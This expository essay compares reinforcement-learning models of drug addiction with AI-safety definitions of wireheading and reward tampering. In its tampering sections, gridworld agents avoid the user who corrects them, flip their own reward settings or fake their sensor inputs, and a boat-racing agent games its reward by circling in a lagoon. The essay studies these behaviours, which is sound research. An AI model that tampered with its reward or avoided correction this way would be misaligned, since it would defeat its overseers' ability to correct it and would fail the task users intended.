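# Addiction models and reward tampering: which part of a reinforcement learner a drug corrupts

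## How a temporal-difference learner works and where a drug could enter it

Computational models of addiction describe drug use as a fault in the way a brain learns and decides. Many of them use reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how agents learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. In these models the drug corrupts one part of the learner, such as the reward it receives or the signal that corrects its predictions, and ordinary learning rules then produce drug-seeking. AI safety researchers study a related problem, loosely called wireheading, in which an artificial agent might get its reward by acting on the mechanism that supplies it. They often cite drug use as the natural example. How good an example it is depends on which part of the learner a drug corrupts.

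Learning models are one of several kinds of addiction model. *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021) also describes economic models, in which a drug is a good that becomes more valuable the more one takes, and homeostatic models, in which the body shifts its set points until it needs the drug to reach them. Redish treats all of these as possible failures of the same decision-making systems, so a learning model can be right about part of addiction without explaining all of it. Learning models share a vocabulary with the AI work, which this section introduces first.

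### Values and prediction errors

A reinforcement learner is always in some state, which is its own classification of its situation. For a laboratory monkey, a state might be "light on, lever within reach". Two situations that the learner classifies alike are the same state, even if they look different to an observer. From each state, the learner takes an action, receives a number as reward (the reward input, R), and arrives in another state. R is the number the learner registers when the juice or food pellet arrives, not the juice or pellet itself.

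A learner that chased only the next R would do badly, since many useful actions pay off late. So for each state it estimates all the reward it can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = expected total of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it is one step away and 0.81 if two steps away. V is the value of the state, and the value function is the collection of these values, one per state.

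The obvious way to check such an estimate is to wait for all the future rewards and add them up, but then the learner would have to remember which of its old estimates needed correcting. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, explain the way around this. If the values are right, then on average the value of a state equals the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. One step later the learner has both numbers, so it can measure any disagreement on the spot:

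δ = R + γV(next) − V(now)

This δ is the temporal-difference error, or prediction error for short. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error, and the learning rate η sets the fraction:

V(now) ← V(now) + ηδ

The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the method in the 1980s, taking their inspiration from data on how animals learn.

For example, a drop of juice always arrives in a certain state, with R = 1, and nothing of value follows, so V(next) = 0. The learner starts from V = 0 with η = 0.1. On the first trial, δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and V rises to 0.1. On the second trial, δ = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, and V rises to 0.19.

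| Trial | R | V before | δ | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.865 | 0.135 | 0.878 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

R is 1 in every row. δ shrinks because V, which the learner subtracts from R, has grown, and learning slows almost to a stop as V approaches 1. (After n trials V is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so it never quite reaches 1.) If the juice doesn't come once V is near 1, δ is about −1 and V starts to fall.

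Redish illustrates prediction error with a soda machine. A buyer who gets two sodas for the price of one becomes more eager to use the machine again, and a buyer who gets none becomes less eager. A buyer who gets one soda, as expected, still enjoys it but is no more or less eager than before. So reward and prediction error can differ in ordinary learning, even without a drug.

Value also spreads backwards in time. If a light comes on one step before the juice and γ = 0.9, the light gains no value on the first trial, because the juice state still has a value of zero when the learner enters it. On the second trial the juice state has V = 0.1, so the step from light to juice gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.09, and the light gains a little value. After many trials the light's value settles at 0.9. By then the juice produces almost no error, but the light produces one when it comes on unexpectedly,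 because the learner moves from a state worth roughly nothing to one worth 0.9.

Many models split the learner into a critic, which stores the values and supplies the predictions used to compute δ, and an actor, which stores how strongly to favour each action in each state. The same δ trains both. A positive error raises the critic's value for the state and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action it just took, so a false δ would distort both predictions and preferences.

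### Blocking

Suppose a rat learns that a light means food. The experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food follows the pair just as reliably as it followed the light alone. Although the sound has now come before food many times, the rat behaves as if only the light predicts food. This failure to learn about a new cue when an older cue already predicts the outcome is called blocking.

Blocking follows from the notation above. The learner adds up the predictions of all the cues present, and the light alone already brings the total to 1, so when the food arrives δ = 1 − 1 = 0 and the sound gains no value. If the food is doubled, δ = 2 − 1 = 1, and the sound gains value along with the light. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts that the psychologist Leon Kamin's demonstration of blocking in rats ruled out the older idea that an animal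 will connect a cue and a reward whenever they occur close together. Later experimenters found that changing the size or kind of reward restored learning about the new cue.

Blocking depends on δ reaching zero, so if a drug kept δ above zero, the sound should still gain value.

### The dopamine hypothesis

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that a small group of midbrain neurons sends to much of the forebrain. Alikaya, Rack-Wildner and Stauffer (2017), in *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, put the number of these neurons at under 200,000 in a rhesus macaque, with fibres running throughout the striatum (a large structure deep in the forebrain) and the frontal cortex. The neurons usually fire slowly and irregularly, at 0.3 to 8 impulses a second, but occasionally fire in brief bursts of 20 to 30 impulses a second. The hypothesis is that these bursts, and the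 matching pauses in firing, carry δ.

It rests first on recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys. In one task that Schultz and colleagues describe, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they burst at the light instead and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell well below its resting rate at exactly the time the juice was due, over a second after the light, with no other signal in between. These are the three cases of the worked example: an unexpected reward, an expected one, and a missing one. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons showed these responses.

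Later work found a closer fit between the neurons' activity and the model. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that the bursts begin within a tenth of a second and last less than a fifth of a second. If the juice comes late, the neurons pause when it was expected and burst when it arrives. They also pass the blocking test. After a blocked cue, they don't pause if no juice comes, but they burst if it does, as they should if the cue predicts nothing.

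There is also causal evidence that extra dopamine activity changes choices. Alikaya and colleagues describe an experiment in which two cues predicted the same juice for a macaque, but the juice that followed one cue came with a pulse of light that activated genetically modified dopamine neurons. The monkey came to prefer that cue. We can't tell from this preference whether the extra activity was an addition to δ or to R, because either would produce it.

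The size of a dopamine burst doesn't always match δ. Schultz reports that when a cue promised an even chance of a larger or a smaller amount, the larger amount produced the same burst whichever cue came before it, even where the amounts differed tenfold. The neurons seem to signal δ divided by the spread of the possible rewards. Gershman (2017), in *Dopamine, Inference, and Uncertainty*, keeps the prediction error and derives the rescaling from a learner that tracks its own uncertainty. This seems a fair repair, though it means that a burst of a given size doesn't translate into a fixed amount of learning.

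### How well the hypothesis stands

Dudhabhate and Costa count the basic finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, across tasks, species and recording methods. They are far less sure of the theory used to explain it, and expect temporal-difference accounts of dopamine to be either much improved or dropped.

The best recent support comes from mice. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, without giving any natural reward. Three signs of δ gradually appeared: a response to the odour, a dip when the stimulation failed to come, and a weaker response to stimulation the mouse could expect. The first two were small, around 5% of the response to unexpected water. In untrained mice, the team then stimulated the striatal neurons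 that carry a value-like signal back towards the dopamine neurons. Dopamine rose when the stimulation began and fell when it stopped, roughly as γV(next) − V(now) would, and a model with discounting fitted the data better than one that only tracked change. The subtraction therefore seems to be built into the circuit. Nathaniel Daw, a Princeton neuroscientist outside the project, told Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, that the result strengthens the prediction-error model, but that how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place remains unclear. This gap matters for drugs because nobody can yet identify where R comes from.

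The strongest recent challenge to the standard model concerns the learning rate, η. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught mice that a tone meant sugar water, with either one minute or ten minutes between trials. The mice with ten-minute gaps learned in about 9 trials and the others needed about 94, so both groups took about the same total time. The dopamine response to the tone scaled the same way. The update V ← V + ηδ does not predict this, because the standard model leaves η free in so simple a task. Burke and colleagues prefer a different model, in which a reward prompts the animal to look back for what preceded it. Their result clearly counts against a fixed η. It is harder to say whether it also counts against δ, and team member Vijay Namboodiri told Mesa only that the new circuit evidence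 does not "totally rule out" the rival model.

Other findings suggest that dopamine carries more than δ. Dudhabhate and Costa list dopamine neurons whose activity doesn't resemble a prediction error at all, responses to a change in the kind of reward when its size stays the same, and a role for dopamine in learning without reward, which is the hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, call the original form of the hypothesis "probably too simple". Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, argue that a burst of dopamine can also drive behaviour directly. If so, a drug might change what an animal does before it has learned anything.

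Much of this is compatible with models of addiction. They mostly require dopamine to act like δ in one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, where Dudhabhate and Costa find the resemblance clearest. The models can still work if dopamine does other things too, although a model that leaves those out will probably miss some of what drugs do.

### Four places for a drug to act

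Several addictive drugs raise dopamine fairly directly. Cocaine blocks its reuptake, so more of it stays in the gap between neurons, and amphetamine promotes its release. If dopamine is δ, such a drug could be corrupting δ itself, R, V or the learner's estimate of which states it is moving between. The learner computes δ from the other three, so a change to any of them would also change dopamine.

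The drug could act as a larger R. If the drug registers as a reward of 5 and juice as 1, the drug's V climbs to 5 while δ falls to zero, as in the table. The learner strongly prefers the drug to juice, but it still learns correctly, and the learning stops.

Or the drug could produce a false δ, as Redish proposed in 2004. Suppose it keeps δ from ever falling below 0.5. With η = 0.1, every dose then raises V by at least 0.05, with no ceiling. Such an error is noncompensable, meaning that it stays positive however high the prediction becomes. (Merely adding 0.5 to each δ wouldn't do this. V would rise by a further 0.5 and cancel it, exactly as it would cancel a larger R.)

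A third possibility is that the drug alters V itself. Suppose it raises the stored value from 1 to 5 while R stays at 1. The next error is 1 − 5 = −4, and V drops to 4.6. Ordinary experience slowly brings V back toward 1, unless the drug keeps raising it or interferes with this correction.

Finally, the drug could alter the state, which is how the learner classifies its situation. The learner may then calculate every number correctly but attach it to the wrong situation. For example, a patient might learn in a clinic that the old cues no longer bring the drug. If the patient's brain classifies the clinic and the street corner as different states, the street corner keeps its old value.

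All four learners keep taking the drug, so drug-taking alone can't distinguish them. They differ in whether the drug's value levels off, whether an expected dose blocks learning about a new cue, and what happens to the value once the drug stops. Which learner's fault do real drugs produce, and does it match anything AI researchers call reward tampering?

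## Formal definitions of wireheading and reward tampering

The word wireheading comes from an experiment on rats. In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds put an electrode into a rat's brain, let the rat wander in an open space and pressed a hand-held button to send current through the electrode for a quarter of a second at a time. Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). He and a colleague, Peter Milner, then tested rats in a chamber where pressing a bar switched on the current. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, called the effect positive reinforcement, psychologists' term for anything that makes an animal repeat what it has just done. Some of Olds's rats later pressed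 a lever for 24 hours without stopping, up to 5,000 times an hour, according to *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*, a figure in a Macmillan textbook.

AI safety researchers have mostly interpreted the current as a large R delivered without food or water. This is a natural reading, but the pressing alone isn't enough to confirm it, because a rat whose δ stayed falsely positive would press just as hard. The reading still shaped the formal definitions, which deal almost entirely with R and the machinery that produces it.

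### Intended and observed reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest set of definitions. The designer of an artificial agent has a task in mind, such as driving to an address, and usually writes a program, called the implemented reward function, that scores the agent's progress. The reward process consists of this function, the sensors that supply it with information, and any channel through which a user can correct it.

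The observed reward is the number that leaves this process and reaches the agent. It is the same quantity as R in the temporal-difference equation. The intended reward, R*, is the number that would encourage the task the designer had in mind:

observed: R(t) = R(S(t); Θ^R(t))

intended: R*(t) = R(S(t); Θ^R*)

Here t counts time steps, and S is the actual state of the world, not the learner's classification of it. Θ^R stands for the settings of the reward function. The same state produces a different reward under different settings. Everitt and colleagues treat the settings as a variable so that events in the world, including the agent's own actions, can change them.

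Most reward functions have no direct access to the world and work from an observation of it, such as a camera image:

O(t) = O(S(t); Θ^O(t))

Θ^O describes how the features that matter to the task relate to the information that reaches the reward function. Taping a photograph over the camera lens changes Θ^O without changing the features themselves.

The world produces an observation, the reward function turns the observation into R, and R enters the learner. The reward input is R itself, but reward-input tampering, which Everitt and colleagues call RF-input tampering, affects the information that enters the reward function.

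### When an agent has a reason to tamper

Everitt and colleagues analyse these situations with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has a square for each of the agent's decisions, a diamond for each reward and a circle for everything else. Solid arrows show what can causally affect what, and dotted arrows show what the agent knows when it decides.

The diagrams help to identify instrumental goals. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. Both conditions can hold only if the variable in question lies on a directed path from one of the agent's actions to one of its rewards. In the simplest case there are two such paths:

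action → state of the world → reward

action → Θ^R → reward

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward by the upper path. The lower one is a possible route for tampering.

The test can rule out instrumental goals but can't prove that they exist, because an arrow means only that one variable can depend on another. For example, if the implemented reward function already gives every state the maximum reward, the diagram still contains the path through Θ^R, but the agent gains nothing by changing the reward function.

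A further rule is that if a variable affects reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot might wipe its camera lens to steer better, even though a clean lens earns no reward in itself.

None of this requires the agent to understand what it is doing. The rat pressing the lever, for example, presumably did not know about the electrodes. Everitt and colleagues expect instrumental goals to matter mainly for agents capable enough to act on them. They leave open which agents those are, but note that agents often become competent at something before they understand it.

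### Tampering with the reward function

A user who deploys an agent assumes that certain conditions will hold, and that under these conditions the implemented reward function will match the intended one, at least eventually. Typical conditions are that the agent won't rewrite the reward program or interfere with the feedback that trains it. Reward function tampering occurs when the agent influences its implemented reward function by making one of these conditions fail.

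The definition covers changes to the program and to its output. In some versions of Super Mario, for instance, a bug lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. The definition also covers feedback tampering, in which the agent interferes with how people train or update the reward function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might write its own update that always gives the maximum reward.

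Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from cell to cell. The agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the intended task is to collect diamonds and leave the rocks outside. At every step the observed reward is

R = Θ^R(diamond) × diamonds in goal area + Θ^R(rock) × rocks in goal area

Each of the two settings is either +1 or −1. Both start out wrong, so the agent gains reward from rocks and loses it from diamonds. One cell holds a user, who corrects both settings when the agent visits. Two other cells hold the settings, and each flips when the agent steps on its cell. The user assumes that the agent will neither avoid the visit nor step on the settings.

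Suppose the board has one diamond and two rocks, all within reach.

| What the agent does | Setting for diamonds | Setting for rocks | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits the user and brings in the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and brings in both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoids the user, flips the diamond setting and brings in everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

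Avoiding the user is feedback tampering, and it already pays better than the intended task. Flipping the diamond setting as well pays best of all, and this is what an optimal agent of the standard kind does. (Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that judges future outcomes by its current reward function can lack this incentive, given some further assumptions.)

The paper lists brain electrodes and drugs among its examples of reward function tampering. It cites Olds and Milner's rats and some human patients with electrodes, and adds that hedonic drugs "can also be seen as directly increasing" pleasure or reward. The classification is weak evidence about addiction because it is only an illustration, and the paper neither offers nor needs evidence about where in the brain's learning system a drug acts.

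Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, classify the same examples slightly differently. They treat the reward function and the reward signal it sends as separate targets, and put electrodes and drugs under corruption of the signal. Corrupting the signal changes the reward only at the current step, while a change to the function may last. The 2021 definition covers both kinds of corruption, but the distinction could matter for drugs. A dose that raises R only while it is active would corrupt the signal, but a drug that changed how the brain responds to all later rewards would corrupt the function.

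Either version is hard to apply to a brain, because no designer set its intended reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that reward function tampering can't be identified from an agent's states, actions and rewards alone. Someone must also specify which part of the world counts as the reward function and which conditions it was supposed to meet. For a drug user, one might say that the reward system is supposed to respond to things like food and water. That seems a reasonable stand-in for a designer's intention, but it is an assumption.

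### Tampering with the reward function's inputs

An agent can also leave its reward function unchanged but feed it false information. The relationship between the world and the agent's observation, Θ^O, normally varies a little, for instance when a robot turns its head. Reward-input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ^O outside the range its designer intended. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

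In the gridworld version, the agent and its reward function both observe only the four cells above and to the right of the agent. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the latest view of the goal area. One cell adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A fifth fake would clear them all, so the best plan is to collect four fake diamonds and then walk to the goal area. If all four visible cells then fall inside it, the observed reward is 4 per step. The intended reward is 0, because no diamond has moved. Moving the board's one real diamond to the goal area would earn 1.

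The path that permits this is

action → Θ^O → observation → reward

The taped pictures also show why the definition refers to features that matter to the task. A camera with a picture taped in front of it still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, but its image no longer depends on the diamonds.

Here tampering stops the agent from seeing where the real objects are, because the agent shares its view with the reward function. An agent with separate sensors could still see them, so its net incentive to tamper would be stronger.

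Everitt and colleagues give virtual reality as a real human case, because a headset feeds the brain's reward system a more interesting scene than the wearer's actual surroundings. On their account, a headset therefore corrupts the reward system's input, while a drug corrupts its output, the reward.

### The delusion box and other formalisms

The idea of false inputs goes back to the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). The box sits between the environment and the agent, and everything the agent observes passes through it. At first it leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it at every step and so choose what it will observe.

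For a reinforcement learner, the observation includes the reward, a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can program the box to output 1 forever. Ring and Orseau derive a threshold for P, the agent's probability that the box exists, above which it will do this. Let r be the reward the agent expects if the box exists but goes unused. Using the box is worth at least P, and leaving it alone is worth at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes perfect reward if there is no box. Using the box is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − r). This threshold is two-thirds when r is 0.5 and about 91% when r is 0.9.

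Ring and Orseau compare their reinforcement learner to a human drug user and find the match imperfect. The learner falsifies only the reward part of what it observes, so unlike the drug user, it can still reason and take in information about the world. In their view, two other agents resemble the drug user more closely, one that seeks a goal defined by its observations and one that tries to predict what it will observe. Both must replace their view of the world to get what they seek, so they stop receiving information about it.

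*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the original rat experiment, because in both cases an action directly increases the observed reward. This seems to conflict with Everitt and colleagues, who classify the rat experiment as reward function tampering and the delusion box as reward-input tampering. Most of the conflict comes from where each model puts the reward. In Ring and Orseau's model, the reward is part of the observation, so the box can overwrite it directly. In Everitt and colleagues' framework, a reward function calculates the reward from the observation, so a box placed around the agent and its reward function can only alter the function's input.

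*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) narrows the delusion box to a function that changes only the reward. In its example, a judge sends a chess-playing agent 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the agent modifies its sensor to report 1 whatever the judge sends.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) defines a more general version, the corrupt-reward decision process, in which every state has a true reward and a corruption function that turns it into the observed reward. For example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The corruption function turns any true reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves the reward unchanged in ordinary states.

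An agent's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best possible agent would. A theorem in this framework shows that if any kind of corruption is possible, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst available strategy. The robot can't tell whether the shower reward or the reward for baking cakes is corrupt, because it learns about each state's reward only from the signal it receives there. A brain that learned about a drug only through R would have the same problem.

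In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) add the agent's beliefs to the possible targets. They list six things that an agent able to modify some of its own parts might corrupt: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the function that produces observations, the agent's beliefs and the procedure that updates those beliefs. They tested the first four in gridworlds, each with a tile that performs the corruption, using an existing simulation for the reward signal and adapting it for the other three. Agents that could plan far enough ahead consistently used the tile, while weaker planners sometimes failed to.

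### Why gaming a reward is a separate problem

A boat-racing game provides an example of what AI researchers call specification gaming. The designers wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, losing every race.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) exclude such cases from reward tampering, which requires the agent to exert improper influence on the reward process itself. The boat didn't alter its reward function, and the function received accurate information about the targets the boat hit. The mistake was in the specification, before the agent did anything.

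The 2017 framework does count the boat race as reward corruption, because it compares only the true reward with the observed one, and the two differ in the lagoon as they do in the shower. That comparison may be enough for a designer who wants to know whether a reward can be trusted. But the two cases need different remedies, because an agent with no incentive to interfere with its reward function will still circle in the lagoon if that function rewards circling.

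The boundary between gaming and tampering isn't perfectly sharp, since Everitt and colleagues describe reward-input tampering as a special kind of gaming, in which the reward function gives the wrong reward because its input is false. The distinction is still useful for thinking about people. Someone who overeats sweets gets a reward through the usual route, from real sugar on the tongue, so if this is a failure at all, it looks more like gaming. A drug that acts directly on the brain's reward machinery is a better candidate for tampering.

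### No place for V or δ

The drug might instead corrupt V or δ. Only one of these works gives either a place of its own.

| Work | What can go wrong | Separate place for V or δ |
|---|---|---|
| Ring and Orseau, 2011 | Observations, including reward; in a second model, the agent's whole program | Neither |
| Everitt and Hutter, 2016 | Reward | Neither |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2017 | Reward | Neither |
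| Everitt and Hutter, 2018 | Reward signal, reward function, observations, value function; in versions with a human in the loop, also the human and the training data | V only |
| Majha and colleagues, 2019 | Reward, observations, beliefs, and the functions that produce them | Neither |
| Everitt and colleagues, 2021 | Reward function, its training, its inputs | Neither |

The belief updates in Majha and colleagues' list revise what the agent thinks the world is like, whereas δ revises how much reward it expects. Corrupted beliefs are therefore closer to a fault in the state representation than to a fault in δ. The same is true of corruption in the belief states that Everitt and colleagues added in 2021 for agents whose reward depends on what they believe.

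The exception is the appendix to the 2018 report, where the full diagram for a pre-programmed reward function includes a value function that the agent's actions can corrupt. Everitt and Hutter call this self-corruption. It comes closest to a drug that overwrites V, although the report's agent calculates its values from its beliefs about the world and has no δ to correct them. The 2021 paper that replaced this report has no value function in its diagrams.

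It does use the letter V in the planning procedures at the end, where V is the total reward the agent predicts from following a policy (a rule for choosing actions). The agent calculates this total for each possible policy and picks the policy with the largest. It doesn't need to keep V from one trial to the next or correct it by experience, so nothing in the procedure corresponds to δ.

This is because the diagrams are meant to show what an agent optimises and which variables it could influence to get more of it. They don't specify how the agent finds its policy, so the conclusions can apply to agents with very different learning methods, including ones that nobody has built yet. For the same reason, the diagrams are a poor guide to faults in learning.

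If the drug that keeps δ from falling below 0.5 delivers the same R as a drop of juice, V climbs without limit. Yet the reward function works as before, its inputs are accurate, and the observed reward equals the intended one, so nothing has gone wrong under the 2021 definitions. This kind of fault could be called update corruption, because the signal that changes values is false while the reward and its inputs are intact.

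Adding V to the diagrams wouldn't turn update corruption into reward tampering. V affects reward only by affecting what the agent does next, so the path would run

action → V → later action → reward

The rule about variables that work only through later actions covers this case. An agent could have a reason to make V more accurate, as with the robot's lens, but it seems to have no reason to make V false, since a false V can only lead it to worse choices. It does have a reason to take a drug that supplies a larger R, because the drug increases the quantity the agent is trying to maximise. Whether drugs belong where Everitt and colleagues put them therefore depends on whether drugs act on R.

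## The drug as a reward

A drug that delivers a large R does not change the learning rule. With the drug at R = 5 and juice at R = 1, as in the earlier example, the drug's learning curve is five times as high as the juice's, so V levels off at 5 and δ falls to zero. *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (Redish, 2004) describes the value function as compensating for the reward, so such a reward is compensable. A light that already predicts the dose should therefore block learning about an added sound, as it does with food.

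The drug's advantage over other rewards also depends only on its size. Redish's simulated agents choose each action with probability proportional to the value of the state it leads to. Such an agent, offered the drug or the juice, would eventually take the drug five times out of six. If the alternative were worth 10, it would take the drug one time in three. These proportions don't change once V has settled, so an agent gives up the drug as readily after ten thousand doses as after a hundred.

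Redish cites experiments in which animals chose cocaine less often when offered more food, and people chose it less often when offered more money. This sensitivity to alternatives fits a compensable reward, but it doesn't rule out a false δ, because a drug whose value is still rising can also lose to a large enough alternative. The two explanations differ on whether users become harder to tempt away as they gain experience.

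Even Redish's rival account relies on the compensable reward to explain the early stages of addiction. The simulated drug has a reward R of 1.0, like a natural reward, plus an error signal of only 0.025 that the value estimate V can't cancel. R explains why anyone starts taking the drug, and the extra signal gradually produces compulsion. With R alone, learning would stop once V settled.

### Rational addiction

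Setting R = 5 does not make the user worse off. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy included the harm in their model and still concluded that taking the drug could be the right choice. They argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the person looks ahead, has stable preferences and maximises utility over time. Utility is an economist's measure of how well off people are by their own judgement, and it plays the role of R.

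Utility at each moment depends on how much of the drug the person consumes (c), how much of everything else (y), and a stock left behind by past use (K):

utility = u(y, c, K)

change in K = c − wK

Here w is the rate at which the effects of past use wear off. With a harmful drug, a larger K lowers utility, so the same dose is less satisfying than it used to be. But a larger K can also increase the utility that one more dose adds. Suppose a new user has a utility of 10 without a dose and 11 with it, while a heavy user has 4 without and 8 with. The heavy user is worse off either way, but gains four times as much from the dose. Becker and Murphy use this to answer the objection that addicts are not happy. On their account, many addicts are miserable but would be "even more unhappy" without the drug.

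A person who looks ahead treats the future harm from a larger K as part of the drug's price. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads that person to consume more later. In their model this happens when

(σ + 2w) × (what each unit of K adds to the benefit of a dose) > (how fast the harm from K steepens)

where σ is the rate at which the person discounts the future. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions. If the left side is large enough, a steady level of use becomes unstable. Someone slightly above it uses more and more, and someone slightly below it drifts down to nothing. A temporary shock can then have permanent effects. Becker and Murphy's example is a soldier who starts using heroin under the stress of Vietnam and comes home with a K just high enough to keep going.

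No part of this learner is faulty. R tracks the person's utility, V can be perfectly accurate, and taking the drug is optimal. The theory also predicts, as a simpler model of habit would not, that people will cut down now if they expect the price to rise later. Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, found that the earlier evidence for this was very fragile. They then ran a better test with monthly data on cigarette consumption, and found that consumption fell after states had passed tax increases but before the increases took effect.

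So smokers seem to look ahead at least somewhat. This doesn't establish the full theory, because a smoker who keeps planning to quit next month, and never does, might also react to an announced tax. The theory has particular trouble explaining why people enrol in courses to stop smoking. A consistent planner who wanted to stop would just stop, and wouldn't need protection from their own later choices.

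Responses to price could in principle distinguish rational addiction from Redish's model. Redish predicts that users become less sensitive to price the more they use, and cites evidence that demand for drugs responds less to cost than demand for natural rewards does. Becker and Murphy predict that long-run responses to permanent price changes tend to be larger for more addictive goods. They put the long-run drop in smoking from a 10% increase in cigarette prices at about 6%. But they expect a small initial response, so a short experiment that finds weak sensitivity to price would be only weak evidence against their model.

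### The drug as relief from a need

Neither model explains why a substance is rewarding. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer decides what is rewarding, as Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) note in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*. An animal has no designer, so homeostatic models derive R from the body's needs.

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from internal variables such as blood glucose and body temperature. Each variable has a level h and a setpoint h*, the level at which the body does best. The drive D measures how far the variables are from their setpoints, and reward is the fall in drive:

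D(h) = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(h_t) − D(h_t+1)

The sum runs over all the variables, and n and m control the shape of the curve. With one variable, n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the squared distance from the setpoint. Suppose the setpoint is 10, a hungry animal is at 4, and each meal adds 3.

| Meal | h before | h after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
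| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The meals are identical, but the first gives three times as much reward as the second, and the third gives a negative reward. At any level of hunger, the reward is still an ordinary R, which a learner can predict and therefore compensate for.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its needs as small as possible. The sum of discounted rewards simplifies to

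D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. The animal can't change D₀, so it can only gain by making the later drives small. (With γ = 1 the second term disappears, so the proof needs discounting.) The total can never exceed D₀ either, which means that an animal with fixed setpoints can't collect more relief than the discomfort it began with. A drug with a constant R of 5 has no such limit.

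For drugs, the most useful part of the theory is a complication. Food takes a while to digest, but dopamine neurons respond to it at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates from taste and smell what a food will do, and computes the reward from the estimate:

r = D(h_t) − D(h_t + x̂)

where x̂ is the estimated change in h. They support this with an older experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Animals that got the water by mouth took up the yellow key, and the others never did, although the water in their stomachs would have relieved their thirst just as well. How much water it took to satisfy an animal depended only on the total, whichever way it arrived. So the reward seems to depend on what the animal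 senses, while satiation depends on what the body receives. Saccharin exploits the difference, because it tastes of calories that it doesn't contain.

*Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder* (Keramati, Durand and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to cocaine. A dose quickly raises an internal variable h, which then falls as the body eliminates the drug. When h is below its setpoint, a dose is rewarding because it closes the gap. Each dose also raises the setpoint slightly, and abstinence slowly lowers it again.

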